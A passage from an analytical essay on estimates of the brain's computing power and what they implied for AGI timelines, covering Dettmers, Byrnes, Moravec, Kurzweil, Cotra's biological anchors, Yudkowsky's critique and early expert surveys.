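| 10,000 × 5 | Synapses on each neuron, over five time steps |
| 5 × 50 × 5 | Five branches on each of 50 dendrites, over five time steps |

The product is 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Multiplying only the neurons, rounds and synapses, which is roughly Kurzweil's method, gives 1.7 × 10^17. The other factors, which come from treating each neuron as a network, make the result 6,250 times larger.

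Dettmers chose five time steps because people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames a second. But his estimate also assumes 200 rounds a second, and at that rate five steps last only 25 milliseconds. Using 30 rounds a second throughout would have made the total nearly seven times smaller.

Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because it omits learning, the signals that proteins carry inside cells, changes in gene activity, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. He thought recent discoveries about such processes had raised estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude.

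A reader of the post objected to this. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, or six or seven for each of Dettmers's operations. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers on an ordinary chip erases far more bits than that. The brain may not work by erasing bits in this way, but if it does, Dettmers's minimum is already close to the physical limit, and the brain could not be doing several orders of magnitude more operations.

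### From operations to dates

The fastest supercomputer in 2015, China's Tianhe-2, reached 33.9 petaflops, or 3.39 × 10^16 FLOP/s, on LINPACK, the benchmark usually used to rank supercomputers. Dettmers preferred a newer benchmark, HPCG, which requires moving much more data, as many practical programs do. Tianhe-2 reached only 0.58 petaflops on HPCG. Increasing that to 10^21 FLOP/s takes 21 doublings.

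Dettmers estimated that the fastest computer would match the brain in 2037 if computing power doubled about once a year. The date would be 2053 with a doubling every 1.8 years, the average over the previous six decades, and 2078 with a doubling every three years, the rate at which network links were improving. He thought 2078 might be quite accurate and a date after 2100 "not too far off". He called the fastest scenario Moore's law, but that usually means a doubling every two years, which would give 2057. In November 2017 he told a reader that AGI would take at least a century at the current rate of progress, and probably much longer.

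Dettmers's forecast for supercomputers has been fairly good. By June 2025 El Capitan, a machine in California, led the HPCG benchmark with 17.4 petaflops. That is a 30-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling about every two years, which falls between his middle and slow scenarios.

He wrongly expected deep learning to run even less efficiently than HPCG on such machines, because the chips would spend so much time exchanging data. Large training runs now often achieve about 20% of their chips' peak speed, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), while Tianhe-2 achieved about 1% of its peak on HPCG. Matrix multiplication can use a number many times after the chip fetches it, whereas HPCG uses most numbers only once or twice.

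### Byrnes's reply

In 2021, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the safety of brain-like AI, examined the multiplication behind the 10^21 figure, but not the forecasts about chips. The multiplication pairs every synapse on a neuron with every dendritic branch, and every recent state of one with every recent state of the other, and counts a separate operation for each combination.

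Byrnes saw no reason to do this. Most synapses are not on a given branch, or even on the same dendrite as that branch. A distant dendrite might be affected by the overall activity of the dendrite where a synapse sits, but not by each synapse separately. A simulation can therefore process the synapses first, pass a summary to each branch, and then combine the branches. Election officials count votes in much the same way. With 10,000 ballots and 250 polling stations, they count each ballot once and then add up 250 totals. This takes 10,000 + 250 steps, about 244 times fewer than the 10,000 × 250 needed to compare every ballot with every station.

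He made a similar point about time. Dettmers multiplied five steps of synapse history by five steps of branch history, a factor of 25. But a simulation can keep a running record of each neuron's state, letting old signals fade a little at each step and adding the new ones. It then doesn't need to go back over the last five steps, which removes the factor of 25.

Finally, most synapses are inactive at any moment, which saves roughly another factor of ten. Together the three corrections come to about 60,000, which Byrnes rounded to 50,000.

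He asked readers not to treat the reduced figure as his own estimate, since he meant only to show that the original was unsupported. For a positive estimate, he deferred to Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of Carlsmith's several methods multiplies the signals crossing synapses each second, about 10^13 to 10^15, by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another scales up from artificial systems that do the work of a small part of the nervous system, such as the retina. Most of the estimates fell between 10^12 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21, which is close to Dettmers's minimum, at less than 10%.

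The predicted date depends far more on the choice of estimate than on how fast chips improve. Applying Dettmers's method to the other estimates, again starting from Tianhe-2, gives the following dates.

| FLOP/s required | Basis | Doubling about every year | Every 1.8 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Dettmers | 2037 | 2053 | 2078 |
| 10^18 | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 2026 | 2034 | 2047 |
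| 2 × 10^16 | Dettmers's figure divided by 50,000 | 2020 | 2024 | 2031 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's middle estimate | 2016 | 2016 | 2017 |

El Capitan nearly meets the third of these requirements. If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right, the fastest supercomputers have had enough computing power since the late 2010s, and only the software still had to be found.

### Why a brain gives no minimum

A perfect count of the brain's operations would show that a machine with that much computing power could be intelligent by imitating a brain, but a better program might need far less. Byrnes gave the example of an oscillator. Brains make one from circuits of neurons that have baffled neuroscientists for generations, while a programmer can produce the same rhythm with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Much of a neuron's chemistry may likewise be a complicated way to do something simple, or may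 only keep the cell alive.

He also doubted that the brain's learning method is very intricate. People can learn rocket engineering, although none of their distant ancestors did. Evolution did not prepare us for anything like it, so the method must rely on very general patterns, such as the fact that things are often made of other things. Byrnes described these as intuitions rather than a rigorous argument.

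Dettmers had anticipated the objection. He wrote that brains use so much energy that evolution should have optimised them heavily, so it was "rather naïve" to expect general intelligence from much less computation. He also discussed an argument he associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that aeroplanes fly well without the complexity of birds. Dettmers agreed that engineers need not copy every detail, but asked where they should draw the line.

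But evolution optimised the brain for animals that had to find food, fight infection and give birth, and it had to use neurons that rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. The brain could be the best possible design under those conditions, and the same design could still be inefficient for proving theorems on a chip.

Dettmers also complained that nobody could disprove the claim that engineers would find more efficient algorithms than the brain's, and that engineers could prove it only by finding them. If his estimate of the brain's computing power is right, they have now done so for many tasks. A language model that uses a trillion weights for each fragment of text performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per fragment. At 100 fragments a second, that is 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about one five-millionth of his minimum for a brain.

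Training takes much more computation, but still little compared with Dettmers's estimate for the brain. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, like the one that trained GPT-6 Astra, would perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second. By Dettmers's estimate, a brain performs that many in about ten days, and a newborn baby learns very little in that time. Either AI gets far more out of each operation than a brain does, or the estimate counts operations that the brain doesn't perform. In both cases, 10^21 FLOP/s is not a minimum for the kinds of work that AI already does.

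### "Physically impossible with classical computers"

Dettmers went further around 2020, in a discussion of AI timelines on the forum LessWrong. By then he was working on very large language models. He wrote that his opinion had not changed and that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", meaning ordinary digital ones. He argued that chips would reach several physical limits within a couple of years and would then fall far short of the brain.

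One limit is heat. An Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts through about eight square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times the power per unit area of a kitchen hotplate. Stacking circuits in layers, as the brain effectively does, would make them much harder to cool. Dettmers also thought factories could never make such dense structures reliably, because their tools were already close to physical limits.

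Memory is another limit. A chip keeps the data it needs soonest in small memories beside its arithmetic units, and the rest in larger memories farther away. A larger memory is slower even when it uses the same technology, because signals travel farther across it. Shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic faster than that of moving data. Engineers could easily put more arithmetic units on a chip, but many would sit idle waiting for data. This is the von Neumann bottleneck that neuromorphic designers try to avoid.

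The third is networking. In the simplest way of training a model on many chips, each chip calculates adjustments to the weights from its own share of the data, and then the chips average their adjustments. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has 200 gigabytes of adjustments. The fastest network links in Dettmers's 2015 post, at 100 gigabits a second, would take 16 seconds to send them once. If calculating the adjustments takes only ten seconds, a faster chip saves almost nothing. Dettmers said that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. The speed of light also sets a minimum delay. A signal takes at least a microsecond to cross 300 metres, and a chip can go through about 2,000 cycles in that time.

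These limits are real, but engineers can often work around them. They send results while the next calculation is under way, give each chip more work between exchanges, and divide models so that the chips exchanging the most data are in the same rack. Nvidia's newer racks connect their GPUs with links more than a hundred times as fast as those of 2015. Dettmers expected some of this, allowing for about a hundredfold further improvement and another factor of 10 to 100 from networks that use only some of their weights at a time.

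OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 operations. The hypothetical hundred-day run on 100,000 GPUs would use nearly 3,000 times as many. That is more than Dettmers's first allowance but within the two combined, so he may have been roughly right about how much more computation was coming. But he was wrong about what that computation would achieve. He wrote that models "will not improve much further", and six years later a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

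Dettmers saw quantum computing as the only realistic path to AGI. If error correction remained manageable as the machines grew, he expected quantum computers to overtake digital ones in 2035 and to be vastly more powerful by 2037. Otherwise, he predicted, AGI would never arrive, though he later moved that part of his forecast to after 2100. He thought that even with quantum computers it might be too hard to supply enough images and video for AGI, but that people would at least have computers with excellent language abilities. Computers using GPUs had those abilities within a few years. He did not explain how a quantum computer would speed up learning, and quantum computers are known to have a large advantage only for certain kinds of calculation.

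Dettmers defined AGI strictly, as a system that responds as a competent person would and makes no "silly" mistakes. A machine could be better than people in many ways and still fall short. He had described his own estimate as very different from everyone else's, but he added that he would largely agree with another participant, Ethan, if the definition allowed stupid mistakes and required only that machines solve problems better than people on average. His claim of physical impossibility therefore applied only to the stricter definition. That claim is still open, since current models sometimes make mistakes that no competent person would.

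### One or two more years of scaling

Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) argues from the computation needed for progress and drops the comparison with 10^21 FLOP/s. Each equal step of improvement in AI takes several times as much computation as the last. For years GPUs improved fast enough to make up the difference, so companies could keep advancing without exponentially higher spending. Dettmers argued that this had ended and that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left" before further gains became physically infeasible.

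Dettmers said that GPUs reached their best performance for the money in about 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers could add only once, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory and shorter number formats. Prices partly support this. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, cost about $10,000, performed 125 trillion 16-bit matrix operations a second and read 900 gigabytes a second from memory. The H100, from 2022, cost about $30,000, performed about 990 trillion operations a second and read 3,350 gigabytes a second. Arithmetic speed per dollar rose about 2.6-fold in those five years, while memory speed per dollar rose by only about a quarter.

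Some of these gains, such as those from using shorter numbers, can't continue. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 roughly doubles a chip's arithmetic speed each time. But four bits can represent only 16 values, and two bits only four, so engineers can't keep halving the number of bits, though they can still improve the 4-bit format. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that its 4-bit format makes training 1.9 times as fast as with 8 bits and triples peak speed when the model is in use, with scores on most tests within about a percentage point. Those are the manufacturer's own figures.

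Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, replied within days with an essay arguing that AGI can happen. Fu leads work on efficient GPU software at Together AI, which sells computing on GPUs and so benefits from confidence in them. He argued that existing chips have much unused capacity. According to Together AI's summary of his case, training often uses only about a fifth of a GPU's peak speed, and running a finished model often uses less than a tenth. He also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what the newest clusters could do.

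Fu's figures imply that training can still get much faster on existing chips, but only up to a limit. Using every GPU perfectly would make training five times as fast, and the 1.9-fold gain from 4-bit numbers would raise that to 9.5 times, close to the order of magnitude he hoped to unlock. Real programs never reach 100% use, and engineers can eliminate the slack only once, much like adding the one-off features on Dettmers's list. Fu's reply therefore undermines the deadline of one or two years more than the long-run argument.

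Better software can also get more out of the same model without a faster chip. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes a small language model that could fix almost none of the bugs in a standard test. It kept misspelling the names of functions it tried to look up. When he added a program that matched each misspelt name to the closest real one, the model fixed 7% of the bugs. Another program that completed its unfinished commands raised this to 14%, and further fixes raised it to 24%, about level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time.

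Dettmers and Fu debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Fu said AI agents could already help with the hardest programming in his field, which is writing the low-level code that tells a GPU how to carry out each operation. Dettmers had argued in his essay that even a superintelligence could not improve this code much, because engineers were already close to the best design. If Fu's figures for unused capacity are right, agents still have plenty of room to improve it.

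### The forecast a year later

Dettmers's essay grew out of a social media thread in which he suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress. Progress continued over the next twelve months, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and digital computers produced or helped to produce proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. These results count against his suggestion that models might stop improving meaningfully. They don't show that scaling alone was responsible, since training methods improved too, and Dettmers had said that research might matter more than hardware.

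His deadline for scaling, about the end of 2027, has not yet passed. Companies are still planning for growth. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that 60 gigawatts of data centres were under construction. It forecast that 50 gigawatts would be added in 2027, enough to power 500 clusters drawing 100 megawatts each. The firm was less certain about 2028, but the largest risk it saw to American construction was a freeze on permits in Texas.

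This spending fits Dettmers's view that progress is becoming much more expensive, but not his view that it is about to become physically infeasible. He made a similar mistake about electricity in 2015, when he called power consumption the biggest hurdle. Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year, and he doubted that anyone could justify building a power plant for a supercomputer. Power was a real engineering problem, but he underestimated how much people would pay to overcome it.

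By December 2025 he had also raised his standard for AGI, requiring it to do economically useful physical work as well as mental work. He thought robots would have limited impact because data from the physical world is so expensive to collect. No machine yet meets that standard, so his claim that AGI will not happen is still unresolved. He does consider AI useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text, and that a model had generated over 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from remarks he had dictated.

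## Forecasts that assumed ordinary digital computers

People who expected ordinary computers to be enough for general AI also made forecasts, and their record is a baseline for judging the claims that it needs exotic hardware. Such a forecast can cover what kind of hardware general AI will run on, how much it will need, and when it will arrive. Most forecasters were badly wrong about at least one of these.

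| Forecast | Kind of hardware | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal (1955) and John McCarthy's later essays | Right so far | Far too low for the methods that worked | None |
| Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998) | Right so far | Close for running a large model, far too low for training one | Good for hardware, mixed for AI |
| Ray Kurzweil (2005) | Right so far | Ample for running a model, too low for training one | Good for supercomputers and conversation, too early for cheap machines |
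| Ajeya Cotra (2020) | Right so far | Open, but probably too high | Open, but probably too late |

The verdict on the kind of hardware is only "right so far" because no machine yet meets the strictest definitions of general AI.

### The Dartmouth view

The field got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) accepted in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that the computers of the day might be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. Still, they thought that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines.

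McCarthy held for half a century that existing computers were sufficient for general AI. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy, his adviser, argued this in many essays and wrote that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He set no date for human-level programs, writing in 1987 that they might take anywhere from 5 to 500 years.

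The computers that AI researchers used in the 1970s performed about a million operations a second. The table shows how long such a machine would need to train some well-known neural networks. The last three estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, as quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026).

| Model | Operations used in training | Time at a million operations a second |
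|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | 16,000 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 10 billion years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 600 billion years |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 5 × 10^25 | 1.6 trillion years |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Over 10^26 | Over 3 trillion years |

The universe is about 14 billion years old.

The old machines could not have run a trained model either. This matters because McCarthy could have objected that training is a way of finding a program automatically, whereas he was thinking of programs that people would write. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs about 350 billion operations for each fragment of text, which would take four days at a million operations a second. Its weights fill 350 gigabytes. The IBM 704, one of the largest computers of the late 1950s, had at most about 150 kilobytes of main memory.

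A far more compact program might still exist. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) describes EQP, a theorem-proving program that ran for five weeks in 1996 on a computer that performed 50 million instructions a second. It proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, roughly one two-billionth of the computation used to train GPT-3. But EQP could do nothing else, and nobody has found a general program anywhere near as small, or proved that there isn't one. McCarthy's claim has therefore been overtaken by events but not refuted.

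McCarthy's argument about exotic machines was better supported. *What is artificial intelligence?* points out that many researchers had invented machines other than computers, hoping they would be intelligent in a different way. The researchers usually simulated their machines on a computer, then doubted they were worth building. So much money had gone into making computers faster that a new kind of machine would have to be very fast to beat its own simulation. Neuromorphic engineers faced this problem in 2018, when GPUs simulated a piece of cortex faster than chips designed to imitate cortex.

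### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought McCarthy was wrong about how much computing power AI needed. In the early 1970s he was writing programs that judged distance by comparing two camera images, and they ran much too slowly on the laboratory's computer. In 1974 he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that matching a whole brain would take about 10^12 operations a second, a million times what his computer could do. Other researchers found this far too pessimistic. Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

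For his later estimates he started from the retina, because biologists knew roughly what it computes and programmers had written software that did the same job. His 1998 calculation has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
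3. The retina repeats this about ten times a second, which makes 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it needs about 10^14.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Either way, he had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per neuron, or per cubic centimetre, as the retina does.

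Moravec looked to chess for support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it examined positions as fast as a general-purpose computer performing 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the match is only weak support for his estimate.

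He predicted hardware speeds well. In 1988 he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2010, and several had done so by the early 2000s. In 1998 he expected home computers to reach 10^14 before 2030. By the mid-2020s, a graphics card costing about $1,000 could reach that speed with low-precision numbers.

The dates for AI itself are harder to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, reads *Mind Children* as predicting human-level AI by about 2010. If so, the prediction failed, since the supercomputers arrived but nobody knew how to make one think. In 1998 Moravec argued that AI would have to wait for cheap computers, because there was little reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine imitating one person when millions of real people were available. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of this speed to begin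 rivalling human intelligence by 2050, so that forecast cannot be judged yet.

AI companies used expensive hardware instead of waiting for cheap machines. At about $30,000 per H100, the chips alone for a 100,000-chip cluster cost about $3 billion. Moravec overlooked that one very expensive model can serve millions of people at once.

A trillion-weight language model writing 100 text fragments a second needs only about twice the computing power he estimated for a brain. Some of this agreement is luck, because a smaller or slower model would give a different number. He underestimated the computing needed for training, although he did foresee that factories would train robots' software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, and then copy the results into each one. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as his estimate for a brain would take about 16 years to perform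 the operations used to train GPT-5.

Moravec considered quantum computers and molecular switches, and judged that "humanlike robots are likely to arrive without their help". He answered engineers who thought ordinary chips were near their limits by pointing to problems the industry had already overcome. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, experienced engineers had warned that light could not draw much finer patterns and that chips would soon overheat. The industry solved these problems, partly with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres, and progress again continued. Moravec expected a new type of switch, based on the interference of electron waves, to take over by then. Instead, manufacturers reached much smaller sizes by redesigning the ordinary transistor.

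Hans Moravec compared advancing computer performance to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Much of this order was right, because machines now prove famous theorems while robots still struggle with housework. However, fluent conversation came sooner than the order suggests.

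### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil's estimate was higher. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he drew on Moravec's retina calculation and similar comparisons for other parts of the brain. These gave 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, but he used 10^16 to be cautious. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed early in the 2010s and $1,000 computers to reach it around 2020. He thought the software would take longer, and predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

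Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations a second in 2011, as Kurzweil expected. His forecast for cheap machines failed. In 2020 a graphics card costing under $1,000 performed about 10^14 low-precision operations a second, a hundredth of his figure. Language models can already pass for people in typed conversation, so his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks likely to hold, although he had in mind a demanding version of the test with hours of questioning.

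As Grabowska and Gunia explain, Kurzweil tied his forecast to Moore's law, and the growth in processors' power has since slowed. AI still reached his conversation milestone because companies bought far more chips and used them more efficiently. His forecast of when machines would talk like people was therefore more accurate than his forecast of the price of the computers they would run on.

### Cotra's biological anchors

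Moravec and Kurzweil had mainly asked how much computing power is needed to run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

In the central version of Cotra's calculation, the model performs about 10^16 operations for each second that it runs, and learns from about 10^13 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 operations. If the model has to work for an hour before anyone can tell whether it did well, training takes 3,600 times as many. Cotra also considered other comparisons, or "anchors", the largest of which counted all the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history, nearly all of it in tiny worms. Her weighted average came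 to about 10^35 operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 needed.

Cotra then projected how fast companies would increase their spending, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the number of operations required. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the resulting chance that some project could afford enough computing was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

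Hadshar also reports that a research team put forecasts by "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, into Cotra's model and left her estimate of the computing required unchanged. The chance of having enough computing by 2030 fell to about 3%, and the median date moved to about 2080.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traced most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She guessed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, with a halving every two or three years. The computation needed for a given level of performance at the frontier has instead fallen by two-thirds each year, halving about every seven and a half months. Cotra had warned that she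 had spent less time on her estimate of the halving time than on any other main part of the model.

Faster algorithms and larger clusters together increased the effective computing behind the best models 10.7-fold a year, while her model implied about 3.6-fold. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

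Crox corrects the date, but Cotra's estimate of the amount of computing needed may also be wrong. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, one operation now achieves as much as about 700 did then. The hypothetical hundred-day run on 100,000 GPUs would perform about 9 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to nearly 10^30 with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's central estimate is still about 100,000 times higher. Either transformative AI is several years of rapid growth away, or it needs much less computing than she thought.

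Cotra has kept moving her forecasts to earlier dates. By early 2026 she was working at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete on its own. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts. Within weeks, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

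### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that brain-based estimates cannot be used to predict when general AI will arrive. He said the date depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph only of the first. As knowledge grows, the computing required falls, and general AI arrives when the available computing meets that requirement. The brain shows only how much computing evolution needed for its very different design.

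Yudkowsky compared forecasting general AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. Nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because people can see that chips and neurons use energy differently. In his view, the forecast based on computation looks reasonable only because people know much less about how each uses computation. He thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a more elaborate calculation. He also noted that her median was thirty years away, which is the interval AI forecasters always choose, according to an old joke by the writer Charles Platt.

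Yudkowsky did not offer a rival model. In 1999 he had predicted that self-improving AI would most likely arrive in 2020, and he counted that prediction among the failures. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reported that he was willing to give roughly even odds on 2030, but only half seriously.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was better at setting a rough upper limit on the date than at picking a year. He argued that by the time some project can afford to train a brain-sized network by known methods, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or by a cheaper route. A new method would bring the date forward without making the calculation useless. Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. He expected the real date to be around 2060, but he found the forecast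 impressive compared with the view of most people in 1988, who thought human-level AI too remote to consider.

Yudkowsky had already questioned whether there was any such limit, because known methods might stop working before they reached human level. He suspected that networks like GPT-3 would level off, as they grew, at about the ability he expected from GPT-4. Models have since improved far beyond that, but they also use newer training methods and more computation on each problem, so their progress doesn't show clearly whether size alone would have been enough.

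Those newer methods are now the main point in dispute. Alexander argues that no new paradigm has appeared since 2020, that progress has been smooth and measurable, and that correcting one number in Cotra's model brings it in line with current forecasts. He credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI before 2050. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that letting models reason at length before they answer is just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One reader replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

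The same essay criticises Alexander's defence of the stranger anchors, that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. It gives the example of an economist whose growth forecast includes the return of Christ at one extreme and gifts from aliens at the other. The average might look sensible, but nobody would trust the method.

Yudkowsky's argument about dates is stronger. Crox's rerun gives 2030 because it uses growth rates measured after Cotra wrote. The evidence available in 2020 suggested much slower progress in algorithms, and Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew how to graph that progress. He also doubted that a single measure of effective computing would track progress for years, but Cotra's defenders are right that it did. Neither side thought that digital chips would be the obstacle.

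Forecasters have since kept Cotra's method of projecting computing power but stopped using the brain to estimate how much is required. The AI Futures Project bases its estimate on METR's measurements of the coding tasks that models can already complete. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

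## What these beliefs did to timelines and to concern about risk

People who think general AI needs hardware that nobody has built should expect it later than people who think ordinary chips will do. They may also worry about it less, because a more distant danger seems less urgent. Researchers have polled AI experts about dates since the 1970s, but hardly any of the polls included a question about hardware. The best evidence therefore comes from individuals who explained how they reached their views.

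### Early polls

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name. The surviving participants from 1956, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students answered multiple-choice questions. The organisers didn't publish the results, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some of them.

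| The earliest that… | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machines will simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| people will understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 49% | 29% | 21% |
| people will understand the brain's architecture well enough to do so | 110 | 46% | 40% | 14% |

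In the poll, 50 people thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence, while only 15 thought that nobody would ever understand the brain's architecture well enough. If everyone who voted on the architecture also voted on machines, at least 22 people must have expected someone to understand the architecture but machines never to simulate all of intelligence. Respondents weren't asked for their reasons, but some may have believed that computers lack something brains have, and others may have balked at the phrase "every other aspect", which could include falling in love.

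*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a March 2009 poll of 21 people at a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence. One question was whether general AI would require quantum computing or hypercomputing (computing things that no Turing machine can). The article, a selection of highlights for a magazine, doesn't give the answers. But few of the participants can have thought that such a requirement would cause a long delay, because their median date for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

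Several participants thought general AI required theoretical breakthroughs, which they expected to come from a few dedicated researchers. Some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning against spending heavily on one approach. When the organisers asked them to imagine an extra $100 billion a year in funding (mistyped as $1 billion on some forms), their predicted dates moved by only a few years. AI companies have since spent more than that, mostly on a single approach, and have got much further than the Japanese project did.

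In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled attendees at a conference in Oxford for their *Machine Intelligence Survey* and received 35 replies. They asked how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a human brain. Eight people expected an emulation, 12 expected something substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected something completely artificial. With so few replies, this result is indistinguishable from an even split. The median date for a 50% chance of a human-level machine was 2050.

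### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies to 549 invitations. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there would be a 50% chance of a machine existing that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also gave probabilities for its long-run effect on humanity, assuming it was built.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
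|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on general AI | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 8% |

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to human-level machine intelligence. People could tick any number of 17 options. Whole-brain emulation was the only exotic requirement listed; the options did not include quantum computers, neuromorphic chips or living tissue. In the general AI group, 46% ticked emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did.

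The group that favoured emulation gave a median date ten years earlier, so believing in emulation does not seem to have made people expect general AI later. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to look for such links, and they found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave.

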